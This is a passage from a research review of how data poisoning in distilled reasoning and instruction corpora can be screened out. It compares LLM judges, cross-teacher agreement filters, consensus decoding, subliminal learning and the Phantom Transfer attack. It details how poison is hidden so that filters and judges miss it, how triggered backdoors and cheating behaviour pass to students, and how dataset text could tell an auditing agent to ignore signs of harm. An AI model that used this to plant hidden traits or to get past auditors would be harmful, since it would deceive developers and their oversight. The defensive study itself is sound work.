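In many of the false alarms, the judge correctly finds a flaw in the trace's quality, but the flaw did not come from tampering. For example, a trace might start to list all 36 outcomes of two dice and drop the list halfway, which breaks the flow, or it might contain an arithmetic slip, which is an inconsistency. Foerster and colleagues point out that such traces are common in reasoning corpora and still valuable for training.

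Wrong answers may account for much of the 43.9%. When Muennighoff and colleagues had a model grade s1K, it marked 46.4% of the answers wrong, and a judge that reads the answer along with the trace can correctly flag those records. Nobody has reported how many records fall in both groups, so the similarity between the two figures could be a coincidence. Running the judge only on records with verified answers would give a fairer estimate of how often it flags sound reasoning.

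Longer clean traces are also more likely to be flagged, even though the judge gives only one verdict per trace. If each step of a clean 100-step trace had an independent 0.6% chance of triggering a flag, the judge would flag about 45% of such traces.

Gemini's lower false alarm rate may be partly due to the instruction to spare sensible branches, but the two experiments cannot confirm this because they also used different models, poisons and scoring methods. The instruction could also lead a judge to miss a poisoned trace that applies a textbook's principle to the reactants, because such a trace looks very much like a sensible branch.

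### Asking for a named behaviour

Both judges checked for inconsistency because, as Chaudhari and colleagues say, the defender does not know what bias the attacker has planted. A developer who knew the bias could ask a much narrower question, such as whether a chemistry trace recommends a book. Detours and arithmetic errors would no longer count against a trace, so false alarms should fall sharply.

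Suppose this narrower judge caught 90% of the textbook traces and flagged 0.5% of the clean ones. These invented rates give a likelihood ratio of 180. In the example corpus, the judge would remove 900 poisoned records and only 495 clean ones. The 100 poisoned records it missed might still be enough for the attack. If the developer also knew the title, a text search would find the textbook traces with less compute.

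A developer without a specific suspicion could ask the judge about broad types of behaviour, such as product recommendations, citations the problem does not need, unfamiliar code libraries and political claims. Each question adds false alarms. If twenty questions each independently flagged 0.5% of clean traces, together they would flag about 9.5%, and the judge would still miss any behaviour not on the list.

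Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a judge on chat data instead of reasoning traces, with a question that came closer to naming a behaviour. Their poisoned examples taught a model to encourage extremists to act, sometimes violently, in ways that would help a particular politician. They mixed these examples with ordinary conversations, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

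| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned among the top-rated | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 | 17.5 |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 | 22.5 |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 | 15.5 |

The share of top-rated conversations that were poisoned fell as the poison became rarer, but the implied ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate changed little. The pooled samples suggest a detection rate of about 41% and a false alarm rate of about 2%. These are rough estimates from 15 flagged conversations, and they assume that each sample contained the expected amount of poison. They are still far better than the results for blended traces. Encouragement of violence is easier to recognise as concerning than a chemistry textbook is. If 1% of records were poisoned, a ratio of 19 would mean that only about one in six flagged records was poisoned.

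Lamerton and Roger also measured how much knowing the target helps, but they tested people questioning a trained model, not a judge reading data. Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty never exposed it with any of five fixed questioning techniques. Telling them which situations activated the loyalty did not help. When they knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on the 7-billion-parameter model.

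Draganov and colleagues found that even a language-model judge given full details of the attack failed to remove the poison from hidden-trait data.

### Time and money

Foerster and colleagues report an average of 45 seconds per call and doubt that such a screen is practical for industrial datasets. At that speed, judging the 114,000 traces of OpenThoughts-114K one after another would take

$$114{,}000 \times 45 \text{ seconds} \approx 5.1 \text{ million seconds} \approx 59 \text{ days}$$

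Clean records took 55 seconds each, which is a more realistic figure for a mostly clean corpus and gives a total of about 72 days. But the calls are independent, so a developer can run many at once. At 45 seconds each, 100 parallel calls would finish the corpus in about 14 hours and 1,000 in about an hour and a half, if the model provider allowed that many.

Parallel calls save time but not money. Suppose each trace is 10,000 tokens long and the judge writes 2,000 tokens before giving a verdict. The prices below are assumptions that span a wide range, not any company's list prices.

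| Assumed price per million tokens, read / written | 114,000 traces | 1.2 million traces |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30 / $1.20 | about $600 | about $6,500 |
| $1 / $5 | about $2,300 | $24,000 |
| $5 / $25 | $11,400 | $120,000 |

For comparison, training a 14-billion-parameter student on 114,000 records would take about 1,500 processor-hours at the rate Chaudhari and colleagues report, or about $3,800 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. Judging the corpus at the middle price would cost somewhat less than that. A company could afford it, but a small research group might not be able to.

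*ToxScreen* (2026), which presents a way to test whether someone has poisoned a model, describes about 24,000 separate calls to a Claude judge as prohibitively expensive and uses an open 8-billion-parameter model instead. A developer could use a cheap judge for a first pass and an expensive one only for the traces it flags, but any poison the cheap judge missed would stay in the corpus.

Human review would cost far more than the judge calls. If the judge flagged 43.9% of OpenThoughts-114K, reviewers would have about 50,000 traces to check, which would take about 25,000 hours at half an hour each.

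### Newer models

Both judges of reasoning traces date from 2025, and there appears to be no published test of a 2026 model on poisoned traces. Newer models may be better at finding the faults, since in Chi and Wang's experiment Gemini-3.1 located planted errors far more often than the older GPT-4o.

Language-model judges that read the whole trace may not produce fewer false alarms. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested whether models could identify security flaws in code. Every general-purpose frontier model wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the sound code. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 64.7% of all samples as vulnerable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 60%. A model specialised for security had a false positive rate of 9.7%. The paper argues for specialised models and attributes the over-flagging to training data with too many examples of vulnerable code. That cause might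 not apply to chemistry or mathematics, but the results are still a reason to measure a new judge's false alarms on known clean traces before trusting it.

### Showing the judge many records

Some poison is hard to detect in any single record. Foerster and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a model to recommend cutting urban immigration to nearly zero. One record might mention pressure on wages, another crowded schools and hospitals, and a third social tension. Each claim could seem reasonable by itself, so a judge that reads one record at a time has little reason to flag any of them.

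Clean examples can also change the effect of poisoned ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a triggered behaviour on its own but plant it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model learned from the clean examples which feature was the trigger. The researchers conclude that judging examples in isolation can underestimate what a model will learn from a dataset.

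In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge of whole datasets. The agent investigated fine-tuning jobs and gave each a risk score from 0 to 10. Eight jobs used known attacks whose individual examples looked harmless enough to pass content moderation, and five were benign. The agent audited each job 20 times.

When it could only view examples from the dataset, the agent detected 23.1% of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. With all its tools, which included questioning the model before and after fine-tuning, it detected 56.2%. A developer who screens data before training has no fine-tuned model to question, unless they train a throwaway student model. The false alarm rate is imprecise because it represents one false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five benign datasets.

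One of the tools is well suited to a reasoning corpus. It used other models to summarise the dataset in pieces, and another model to combine the summaries for the agent. This helped expose an attack that made up only 1% of its dataset and that the agent had tended to miss when it looked at a few examples.

The way the developer divides a corpus of reasoning traces would matter, because a model that can read a million tokens could take only about 100 traces of 10,000 tokens at a time. If the developer divided s1K at random, each group would contain about one of the ten textbook traces, and a summary could easily leave out a book that only one trace mentions. Grouping the organic chemistry traces together would put all ten in one or two groups, where a repeated credit to an unknown author should stand out. The false links would also be easier to notice if the judge saw the same odd claim in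 dozens of traces. Nobody seems to have tested either idea on long traces.

An attacker can also target the judge through the text it reads. Egler and colleagues warn that an attacker could use examples in the dataset to tell the auditing agent that the data is harmless and that it should ignore any sign to the contrary. Their attempts to distract the agent failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

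## Agreement between different teachers

An agreement filter keeps a record only if other models reach or support the same result. An attacker's text can influence a judge that reads it, but not a second teacher that solves the question without seeing the trace.

"Agreement" can mean that several models give the same final answer, that a second model assigns the first model's trace a high probability or rates it as convincing, or that several separately collected datasets train a student towards the same behaviour. A trace that passes one of these checks may fail another.

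### Matching final answers

To compare answers, the developer gives each question, without its trace, to one or more other models. The developer then converts the answers to a common form, so that 1/2 matches 0.5, and keeps the record if enough of them match. When there are many answers, developers often treat the most common one as correct.

NVIDIA's OpenMathReasoning corpus partly relies on this method. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes generating up to 32 solutions per problem with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and removing those that missed the expected answer. Where the builders had no extracted answer, they used the most common answer among the solutions. This can give one teacher more votes than another, so a compromised teacher that produced 24 of 32 solutions could outvote the other.

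Guha and colleagues also tried a majority filter while designing OpenThoughts3, giving GPT-4o-mini all the responses to a question at once. *Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026* (2026), which distils traces about long videos, uses a stricter rule, keeping a trace only if its answer matches the reference and all three sampled passes agree. This left 2,936 traces. The three passes apparently come from the same teacher, so their agreement shows that the teacher is consistent, which a compromised teacher could be too.

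Using several teachers does not by itself cross-check their traces. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) describes the common practice of collecting one trace from each teacher and keeping the best for each problem. Each record still depends on a single teacher.

### A second model's opinion of the trace

A developer can also use a second model to check the trace itself, either by measuring the trace's perplexity under that model or by asking the model whether the reasoning is sound. Computing perplexity with a different model does not remove the dilution problem in long traces.

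*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tests a cross-check on data for training models that score reasoning steps. The experimenters kept a solution only if a language-model judge's label and an estimate from sampled continuations put the error at the same step. Only about 40% of 860,000 examples passed, but a scorer trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

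The same rule might catch some of the false links that sampled continuations miss. A good judge would object to the claimed equivalence, so the rule would remove the record. But if the rule also removed 60% of clean records, its likelihood ratio could not exceed 1.7.

### Whether other teachers share the poison

Agreement filters assume that poison in one teacher is absent from the others. This assumption is reasonable if someone downloads a corpus, edits its traces and uploads the result. The poison is then absent from the teacher that wrote the original traces and from any other model that has not trained on the edited corpus.

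The assumption is weaker if the attacker compromised a model or dataset that several teachers share. Two teachers may be fine-tuned from the same base model or trained on the same older model's traces. They may also have trained on corpora that have different names but overlapping contents, such as OpenThoughts2-1M and OpenR1-Math.

Suppose each of three teachers has an independent 5% chance of carrying a particular poison. The chance that at least two carry it is

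$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

Now suppose two of the three teachers inherit any poisoning from a common ancestor, which has the same 5% chance of being poisoned. The chance of a poisoned majority is then 5%, so the vote is no safer than relying on one teacher.

### How often models make the same mistake

No study in this literature measures how often commercial teachers have the same deliberate poison, but several measure how often models make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The comparison includes only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will often agree just by being right.

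| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face data, agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture, with other listed features held constant. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. The two strongest teachers available to a developer may therefore make many of the same errors.

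Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Names and publishers therefore don't reliably show which teachers are independent.

Larger panels of models also agree on wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

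These figures come from multiple-choice tests, which offer few wrong answers to choose from. Two models that get a long calculation wrong have many more ways to differ. Shared mistakes are also not evidence of shared poison, and an edit made to a trace after a teacher wrote it will not appear in other teachers' traces, however similar the teachers are. The measurements matter most for poison that entered upstream, because they show that apparently separate models can have much in common.

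### What the filter discards on hard problems

Suppose teacher A answers 80% of problems correctly and teacher B answers 70% correctly, independently of each other. Requiring B to be right as well discards

$$0.80 \times (1 - 0.70) = 24\%$$

of all problems, although A had solved them. That is 30% of A's correct traces.

Without reference answers, the developer can only require A's and B's answers to match. Both are right on 56% of problems and both are wrong on 6%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the problems they both miss, as on HELM, their answers will match on another 3.6% of problems. The filter then keeps 59.6% of clean records and removes 40.4%. About 94% of the answers it keeps are right, up from 80% before filtering.

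This filter should also catch most triggered wrong answers, since B has not learned the trigger and would rarely give the attacker's answer. If it caught all of them, its likelihood ratio would be about 2.5. Checking A's answers against a reliable reference would give a ratio of 5, because it would remove only the 20% of clean records that are wrong.

Assuming that the teachers' results are independent is unrealistic, because the same problems are usually hard for both. With these accuracies, the share of problems that A solves and B does not could be from 10% to 30%. In the following example, half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and the teachers' results are independent within each half.

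| Problems | A right | B right | A right but B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 98% | 95% | 4.9% |
| Hard half | 62% | 45% | 34.1% |
| All | 80% | 70% | 19.5% |

The overall loss is smaller than 24%, but most of it falls on hard problems. Traces on hard problems make up 39% of A's correct traces but only 23% of those left after filtering. Choosing a B that resembles A would reduce the loss but weaken the check, since an exact copy of A would discard very little and share all of A's poison.

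Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, examined this kind of filtering on real data. Earlier researchers had compared a weak and a strong teacher using only the problems both solved, so that the two training sets covered the same questions. Kajitsuka and colleagues point out that this removes the hard cases only the strong teacher can solve. In their own experiments on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the filter consistently made the students worse. Their results fit the calculation, though most come from single runs on small test sets.

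Giving B several attempts would keep more hard problems. If B is right 45% of the time on each independent attempt, it has a 91% chance of being right at least once in four. But more attempts also make B more likely to match a poisoned answer. Suppose a hard question has four options and B's wrong answers are spread evenly across the three wrong ones. B's chance of choosing the attacker's option at least once rises from 18% with one attempt to about 56% with four, so the detection rate falls from 82% to 44%.

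### Why both test traces pass

The textbook trace ends with the iodide, which a competent second teacher would also choose. The factorial record for x = 5 gives 120 as its final answer, and so would the second teacher. Both records pass because the developer compares only the final answers. Comparing the number the factorial trace actually reaches, which is 30, would expose the switch when x = 5, but this check would fail from x = 15 onwards, where both products end in 000.

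Filtering by answers can raise the poisoned share of a corpus. The example corpus of 100,000 records contains 1,000 poisoned traces, all with correct answers. The matching filter above would keep 59.6% of the clean records, including some with wrong answers, and 70% of the poisoned ones, since B solves 70% of the problems.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | 1,000 | 700 |
| Clean records | 99,000 | about 59,000 |
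| Poisoned share | 1% | 1.17% |

The likelihood ratio is 0.74, which is worse than random deletion. An attacker who altered only easy questions, where B is right 95% of the time, would keep 950 poisoned records and raise their share to about 1.6%.

### Comparing traces step by step

Comparing different teachers' traces might reveal manipulation that comparing their final answers would miss. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) builds on the idea that correct solutions to a problem share some key decisions. If so, a developer could look for traces that skip those decisions or add steps that no other solution contains.

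Checking a trace for skipped decisions is a suitable way to detect the false link. *ConsensusBench* (2026) collects correct solutions from several models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and uses GPT-5.2 to extract the points they share. For the last three digits of a factorial, one shared point might be that every factorial from 15! onwards ends in 000 because it has at least three factors of 5 and three of 2. A trace that switches to Fibonacci numbers would probably leave this out. The textbook trace would pass, because it still contains all the necessary chemistry.

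To catch the textbook, the developer has to look for added steps, because another teacher solving the same problem would have no reason to credit *The Organic Chemist*. But correct solutions also contain many steps that other correct solutions lack. For example, the two ways of finding the expected sum of two dice reach the same answer with almost no steps in common.

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) compares five traces of the same problem and drops any step whose connection to earlier reasoning appears in too few of them, including any step that only one trace takes. Applied after a milder first filter, this comparison removed 35% to 53% of the steps on logic problems and 45% to 70% on mathematics. On one logic dataset, it removed more steps from GPT-5.4-nano's traces than from Gemini's because GPT-5.4-nano broke up proofs less consistently across its five traces.

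Some of the removed steps were presumably wrong. But if most were sound, even a filter that caught every planted step in mathematics would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 to 2.2 per step. Hard problems would again be more likely to be lost, because a developer needs several good solutions to compare. *ConsensusBench*, for example, drops any problem with fewer than three correct solutions.

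A narrower comparison would probably raise fewer false alarms. The developer could have a second teacher solve each problem, then list the people, books, products and code libraries named only in the first trace. In mathematics this list should be short. In a corpus with sixteen traces per question, the developer could compare those traces with one another instead of using a second teacher, although an attacker could add the same message to all of them. Either version would miss the false link, which names nothing unusual, and the method appears to be untested on reasoning corpora.

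### Agreement between whole datasets

A developer can also compare what different datasets teach. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Consensus for Mitigating Hidden Behaviors from LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each source's data. They generate text by combining the copies' probabilities for each next token, which is called consensus decoding. They assume that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted one. The developer has to know which source each record came from, but doesn't need to know which sources are bad.

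Their simpler rule gives each token *v* the lowest probability that any copy assigns to it, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$s(v) = \min_i \pi_i(v), \qquad \pi_{\min}(v) = \frac{s(v)}{\sum_u s(u)}$$

Suppose a copy trained on a poisoned source gives a 60% probability to starting a textbook recommendation and 40% to continuing normally, while a copy trained on a clean source gives 1% and 99%. Averaging them would give the recommendation a 30.5% chance. The minimum rule takes the lower probability for each option, 1% and 40%, which become 2.4% and 97.6% after rescaling.

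The other rule compares each copy with the base model. If every copy raises a token's probability, or every copy lowers it, the rule applies the smallest of those changes. If some raise it and others lower it, the rule keeps the base model's probability. In the example, if the base model also gives 1% and 99%, the recommendation's probability returns to 1%.

Narang and colleagues tested this base-relative rule on hidden traits. Each of two sources contained number sequences from a model instructed to prefer pandas or eagles. Both sources also taught the student to end responses with a joke, as a stand-in for useful behaviour. A model trained on the pooled data kept the jokes but also some of the animal preference. With consensus decoding, 88.3% of responses had the joke marker, and the combined preference for the two animals was 1.56 percentage points above the base model's, a difference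 small enough to be sampling error.

Another experiment combined four copies of a model, each trained on either harmful or sound medical advice. All four also learned to classify users' requests. The table shows the share of 80 medical responses that contained harmful advice. The quorum rule uses the third-highest probability among the four copies, so the combined model can adopt a behaviour that three of them share, even if the fourth does not.

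| Harmful sources | Pooled training | Quorum of three | Minimum | Base-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 21% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 2 of 4 | 24% | 16% | 16% | 5% |
| 3 of 4 | 43% | 45% | 16% | 4% |

The quorum worked well against one harmful source and failed against three, as its definition implies. The base-relative rule worked well throughout, because a single dissenting copy returns a token to the base model's probability, but it cannot remove harmful behavior the base model already has. All the consensus rules classified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model. Within each group, harmful and sound, the copies trained on the same data with different random seeds, so the experiment did not test independently collected datasets.

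Consensus decoding is limited as a screen for a corpus because it never identifies or removes a bad record. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* that it stops a trait from being expressed but does not prevent a model from learning it from any individual dataset. The copy trained on the panda data still has the preference.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by generating new training data with the consensus decoder. Narang and colleagues trained a new student on 4,416 such responses, unfiltered. The student kept the joke marker in 86.17% of responses and had an excess animal preference of 0.55 points. The new data replaces the original datasets, which remain as poisoned as before. In a separate test with five harmful medical sources and one sound one, a student trained this way gave harmful advice in 12 of 320 responses,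 compared with 5 for the decoder, though the two runs were not fully matched.

None of these experiments used long reasoning traces. Generating each token requires a pass through every copy, so rewriting 100,000 traces of 10,000 tokens with four copies would take 4 billion passes. But all the copies continue the same partial text, which avoids some of the difficulty of comparing finished traces that use different reasoning steps.

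Teachers can still fail to agree because they use different words. When one source taught the marker "Joke:" and another taught "Humor:", the minimum rule kept either marker in only 5 of 128 responses. Matching short continuations by meaning raised this to 111. Two teachers that phrase the same algebraic step differently might need similar matching. The minimum rule could also remove a useful behavior that only one teacher shows, such as checking its arithmetic.

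Agreement between datasets is also misleading if they secretly share a source. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that one actor posing as several suppliers could manufacture the agreement their method needs. Egan and colleagues instead treat agreement as a reason for suspicion. When several datasets on different tasks come from one teacher, they consider the change that the datasets most consistently produce in the student a possible hidden trait.

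## Traits that no single trace reveals

A student can pick up its teacher's preference from text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. A student trained on those lists then preferred owls too.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the experiment with two other models in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. One record from their owl-loving teacher starts with the numbers 988, 86, 218, 192 and 483, and the teacher continues with the same numbers in a different order. Nothing in the record relates to owls, so a text search for "owl" returns no match, and a judge looking for inconsistencies has none to find.

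Cloud and colleagues found that reasoning traces can also transmit a trait. They had a misaligned teacher model, one with harmful dispositions its developers would not want, write step-by-step solutions to the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Student models trained on those solutions became misaligned too.

Egan and colleagues used the same kind of traces to pass on animal preferences, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. The student seldom showed the preference when asked about its favourite animal in the usual way. It did so more often when the questions ended with a chain-of-thought suffix, which made them more like the training prompts. A developer who tests a reasoning model only with short, direct questions could therefore miss a trait it learned from reasoning traces.

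### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. As Egan and colleagues summarise it, one sufficiently small training step on text the teacher wrote, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates the effect. Suppose both weights start at 0, and teaching the model to love owls raises *a* to 1. This trained model is the teacher, and the student is a copy with the starting weights. On an input unrelated to owls, the model's output is 0.1*a* + *b*, so the teacher outputs 0.1 and the student outputs 0. Training the student to match the teacher changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's effect on the output. With a learning rate of 0.1, *a* rises by 0.001 and *b* by 0.01. Most of the change is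 in *b*, but the rise in *a* also moves the student slightly towards loving owls.

The same reasoning works for any number of weights. Let *δ* be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let the matrix *J* describe how the outputs respond to the weights. The error is approximately *Jδ*, and a training step with learning rate *η* changes the weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*. The dot product of that step and *δ* is *η*‖*Jδ*‖², which is never negative. In a model with different starting weights, *a* might have nothing to do with owls, so matching the teacher's output need not bring the student closer to the preference. The theorem covers only one tiny step and does not predict how strong the trait will be after full training.

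Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between the trait and the numbers is a learned association or an accidental pattern in the weights. If it is learned, a teacher that loves cats might choose nine more often because people say cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should obscure learned associations, but it made the shift in preferences 1.9 times larger in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 1.3 times larger in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This supports the accidental-pattern explanation, although they tried only one version of the noise test and do not claim that noise is the only cause.

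Their explanation also fits two earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. If the link between owls and numbers is accidental, a slightly different list may have no link to owls.

### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass between models with different bases, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls* (October 2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues found the same for a skill. They trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters in phrases, had it answer everyday instructions unrelated to counting, and trained students on the answers. In the strongest version, a student with the same base improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy. A student built on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron to 80.9%,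 so it was able to learn the skill.

More harmful traits can also pass between models that share a base. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students on the teachers' number sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on no other prompts. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

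In both results, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which a downloaded corpus of traces does not normally include. When a student trained on the number sequences as plain text, the French backdoor needed 4.5 million records instead of 90,000 and reached at most 17.0%. The letter-counting students, however, learned from only 11,000 plain-text answers.

Phantom Transfer, an attack by Draganov and colleagues, provides contrary evidence, because its poison passed from a Gemma-3 teacher to students from several other model families. After training on 20,000 records, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan in 96% of its answers about its favourite president, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 74%. Students trained on clean versions of the data never named him. The strength of the effect was hard to predict. On data that promoted Catholicism, Qwen scored 12% and Llama 40%.

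These results are probably compatible, because the attacks may work in different ways. Number sequences carry almost no meaning, so an accidental pattern in shared weights is a good explanation for transfer through them. Phantom Transfer uses ordinary language. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different families learn similar associations between subtle wording and the things people describe with it, though they have not identified which features carry the preference. A developer could probably reduce transfer through number sequences by choosing a student from a different family than the teacher, but this would not stop Phantom Transfer.

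### How Phantom Transfer hides the preference

Draganov and colleagues used the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, an older public dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. They told the teacher model to love one of four targets (Catholicism, Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to answer as briefly as possible. They then removed every record matching any of about 100 search patterns for the target. GPT-5.1-mini rated each remaining record three times for favourable sentiment, and the researchers discarded any record that received a rating above zero.

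The surviving records look harmless. In the United Kingdom set, the teacher describes an API as "A software intermediary" and converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit. The experimenters measured success by asking each student roughly 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counting how often it named the target. Students trained on clean data named the target less than 1% of the time.

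They then tried eleven defences. Some of these were "oracle" versions, which had information that a real developer would lack.

- **Random deletion** removed 10% of the records, as a baseline.
- **Word frequency** removed records containing words that were unusually common compared with a reference dataset. The basic version used the original Alpaca answers as its reference. The oracle version used a clean dataset made in the same way as the poisoned one.
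- **The language-model judge** was GPT-5.1-mini. The basic version read up to 1,000 records, decided what looked suspicious and removed matching records. The oracle version knew the target and how the experimenters had made the data, and had examples of what to look for.
- **Paraphrase** had GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every answer.
- **Four embedding methods** (activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forests) looked for unusual records. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, from a separate model.
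- **A trained classifier** learned from labelled samples of clean data and of all four kinds of poison, then removed everything it did not label clean.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after each defence. The last column averages the same measure over four students and four targets. All the data came from the Gemma-3 teacher.

| Defence | Records removed | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average of 16 runs |
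|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% | 51% |
| Random deletion | 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% | 53% |
| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% | 53% |
| Judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% | 48% |
| Paraphrase | 0% | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% | 36% |
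| Spectral signatures | – | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | – |
| Activation clustering | – | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | – |
| Isolation forest | – | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | – |
| SPECTRE | – | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | – |
| Trained classifier | – | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | – |

With about 50 questions per run, a true rate of 50% can easily come out 14 points higher or lower, so most differences within a column could be due to chance. The averages vary less, and only paraphrasing clearly lowered them. After paraphrasing, students still named the target far more often than students trained on clean data.

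Because every record in these datasets was poisoned, the share removed is also the detection rate. On clean data, the basic word-frequency method had a false alarm rate of 3.6%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1 to 1.4. It mostly reacted to code formatting. The basic judge flagged 7.8% of the clean records, a higher share than in any poisoned set. It chose new themes for each dataset, so its rates on clean and poisoned data do not form a proper likelihood ratio. In the Catholicism set, the judge removed requests for random passwords and an answer that read only "REDACTED".

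Some of the records the oracle judge removed hint at the target. In the Catholicism set, the teacher completed a rhyme for "fire, spire" with "choir". In the Stalin set, it invented the password "Vostok77", and in the United Kingdom set, it gave tea and rain as examples of liquids. But removing these records barely changed the result, so records that a well-informed judge could not recognise also transmitted the preference.

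The defences worked on easier poison. Both basic screens caught every record in a dataset where the trigger was the odd word "BadMagick". A GPT-5 judge also removed all 1,035 records of two attacks that hid multiple-choice answers in harmless-looking replies, and kept all 1,035 clean ones. For those attacks, the judge had a codebook listing which reply stood for which answer. Nobody has such a codebook for Phantom Transfer, so a defender can know how the data was made without knowing what to look for in it.

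The classifier did not have a codebook either, but it could learn from labelled examples. It was still right only about 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among its five categories. It was best at recognising the Stalin data, and that was the only attack it stopped.

### The poisoned share

The test was harder on some defences than a real corpus might be, because every record was poisoned. Deleting records left a smaller dataset that was still wholly poisoned, so it could help only if the deleted records carried most of the preference. The embedding methods were at a particular disadvantage because they detect a poisoned minority by how it differs from a clean majority, which these datasets lacked.

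In an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, the poisoned share of the dataset largely determined whether the attack worked. They trained Gemma-3 on mixtures of poisoned and clean records about Catholicism. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records was as potent as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both were 40% poisoned. For attacks with triggers, by contrast, Souly and colleagues found that a roughly fixed number of poisoned records was enough.

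One plausible reason for the difference is that clean records seldom contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the response to it. A general preference, by contrast, affects many ordinary answers, and training on clean records moves those answers back towards normal.

If the same holds for reasoning corpora, someone who can alter only 1% of the traces would struggle to plant a general preference in this way. A compromised teacher is a greater danger, because one teacher often writes a whole corpus, as QwQ-32B did for OpenThoughts3. Adding a second teacher helps only if it does not share the preference. Draganov and colleagues took half the training answers from Gemma-3 and half from GPT-4.1, and instructed both to love the same target. The student still named the target in 22% to 44% of its answers.

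However, a successful attack can include clean data. In a triggered version, half of the 50,000 records were clean. For the other half, the teacher rewrote the questions under an instruction to love Reagan and answered them under an instruction to love Catholicism. Students learned to favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan, and neither the oracle judge nor paraphrasing prevented this. Using Catholicism as the trigger for favouring Reagan worked much worse.

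Attackers also cannot count on success with every target. In a test of 30 public figures on Gemma-3 27B, only 11 gained 10 percentage points or more. Neil Armstrong gained 54 points, while Pablo Picasso gained none.

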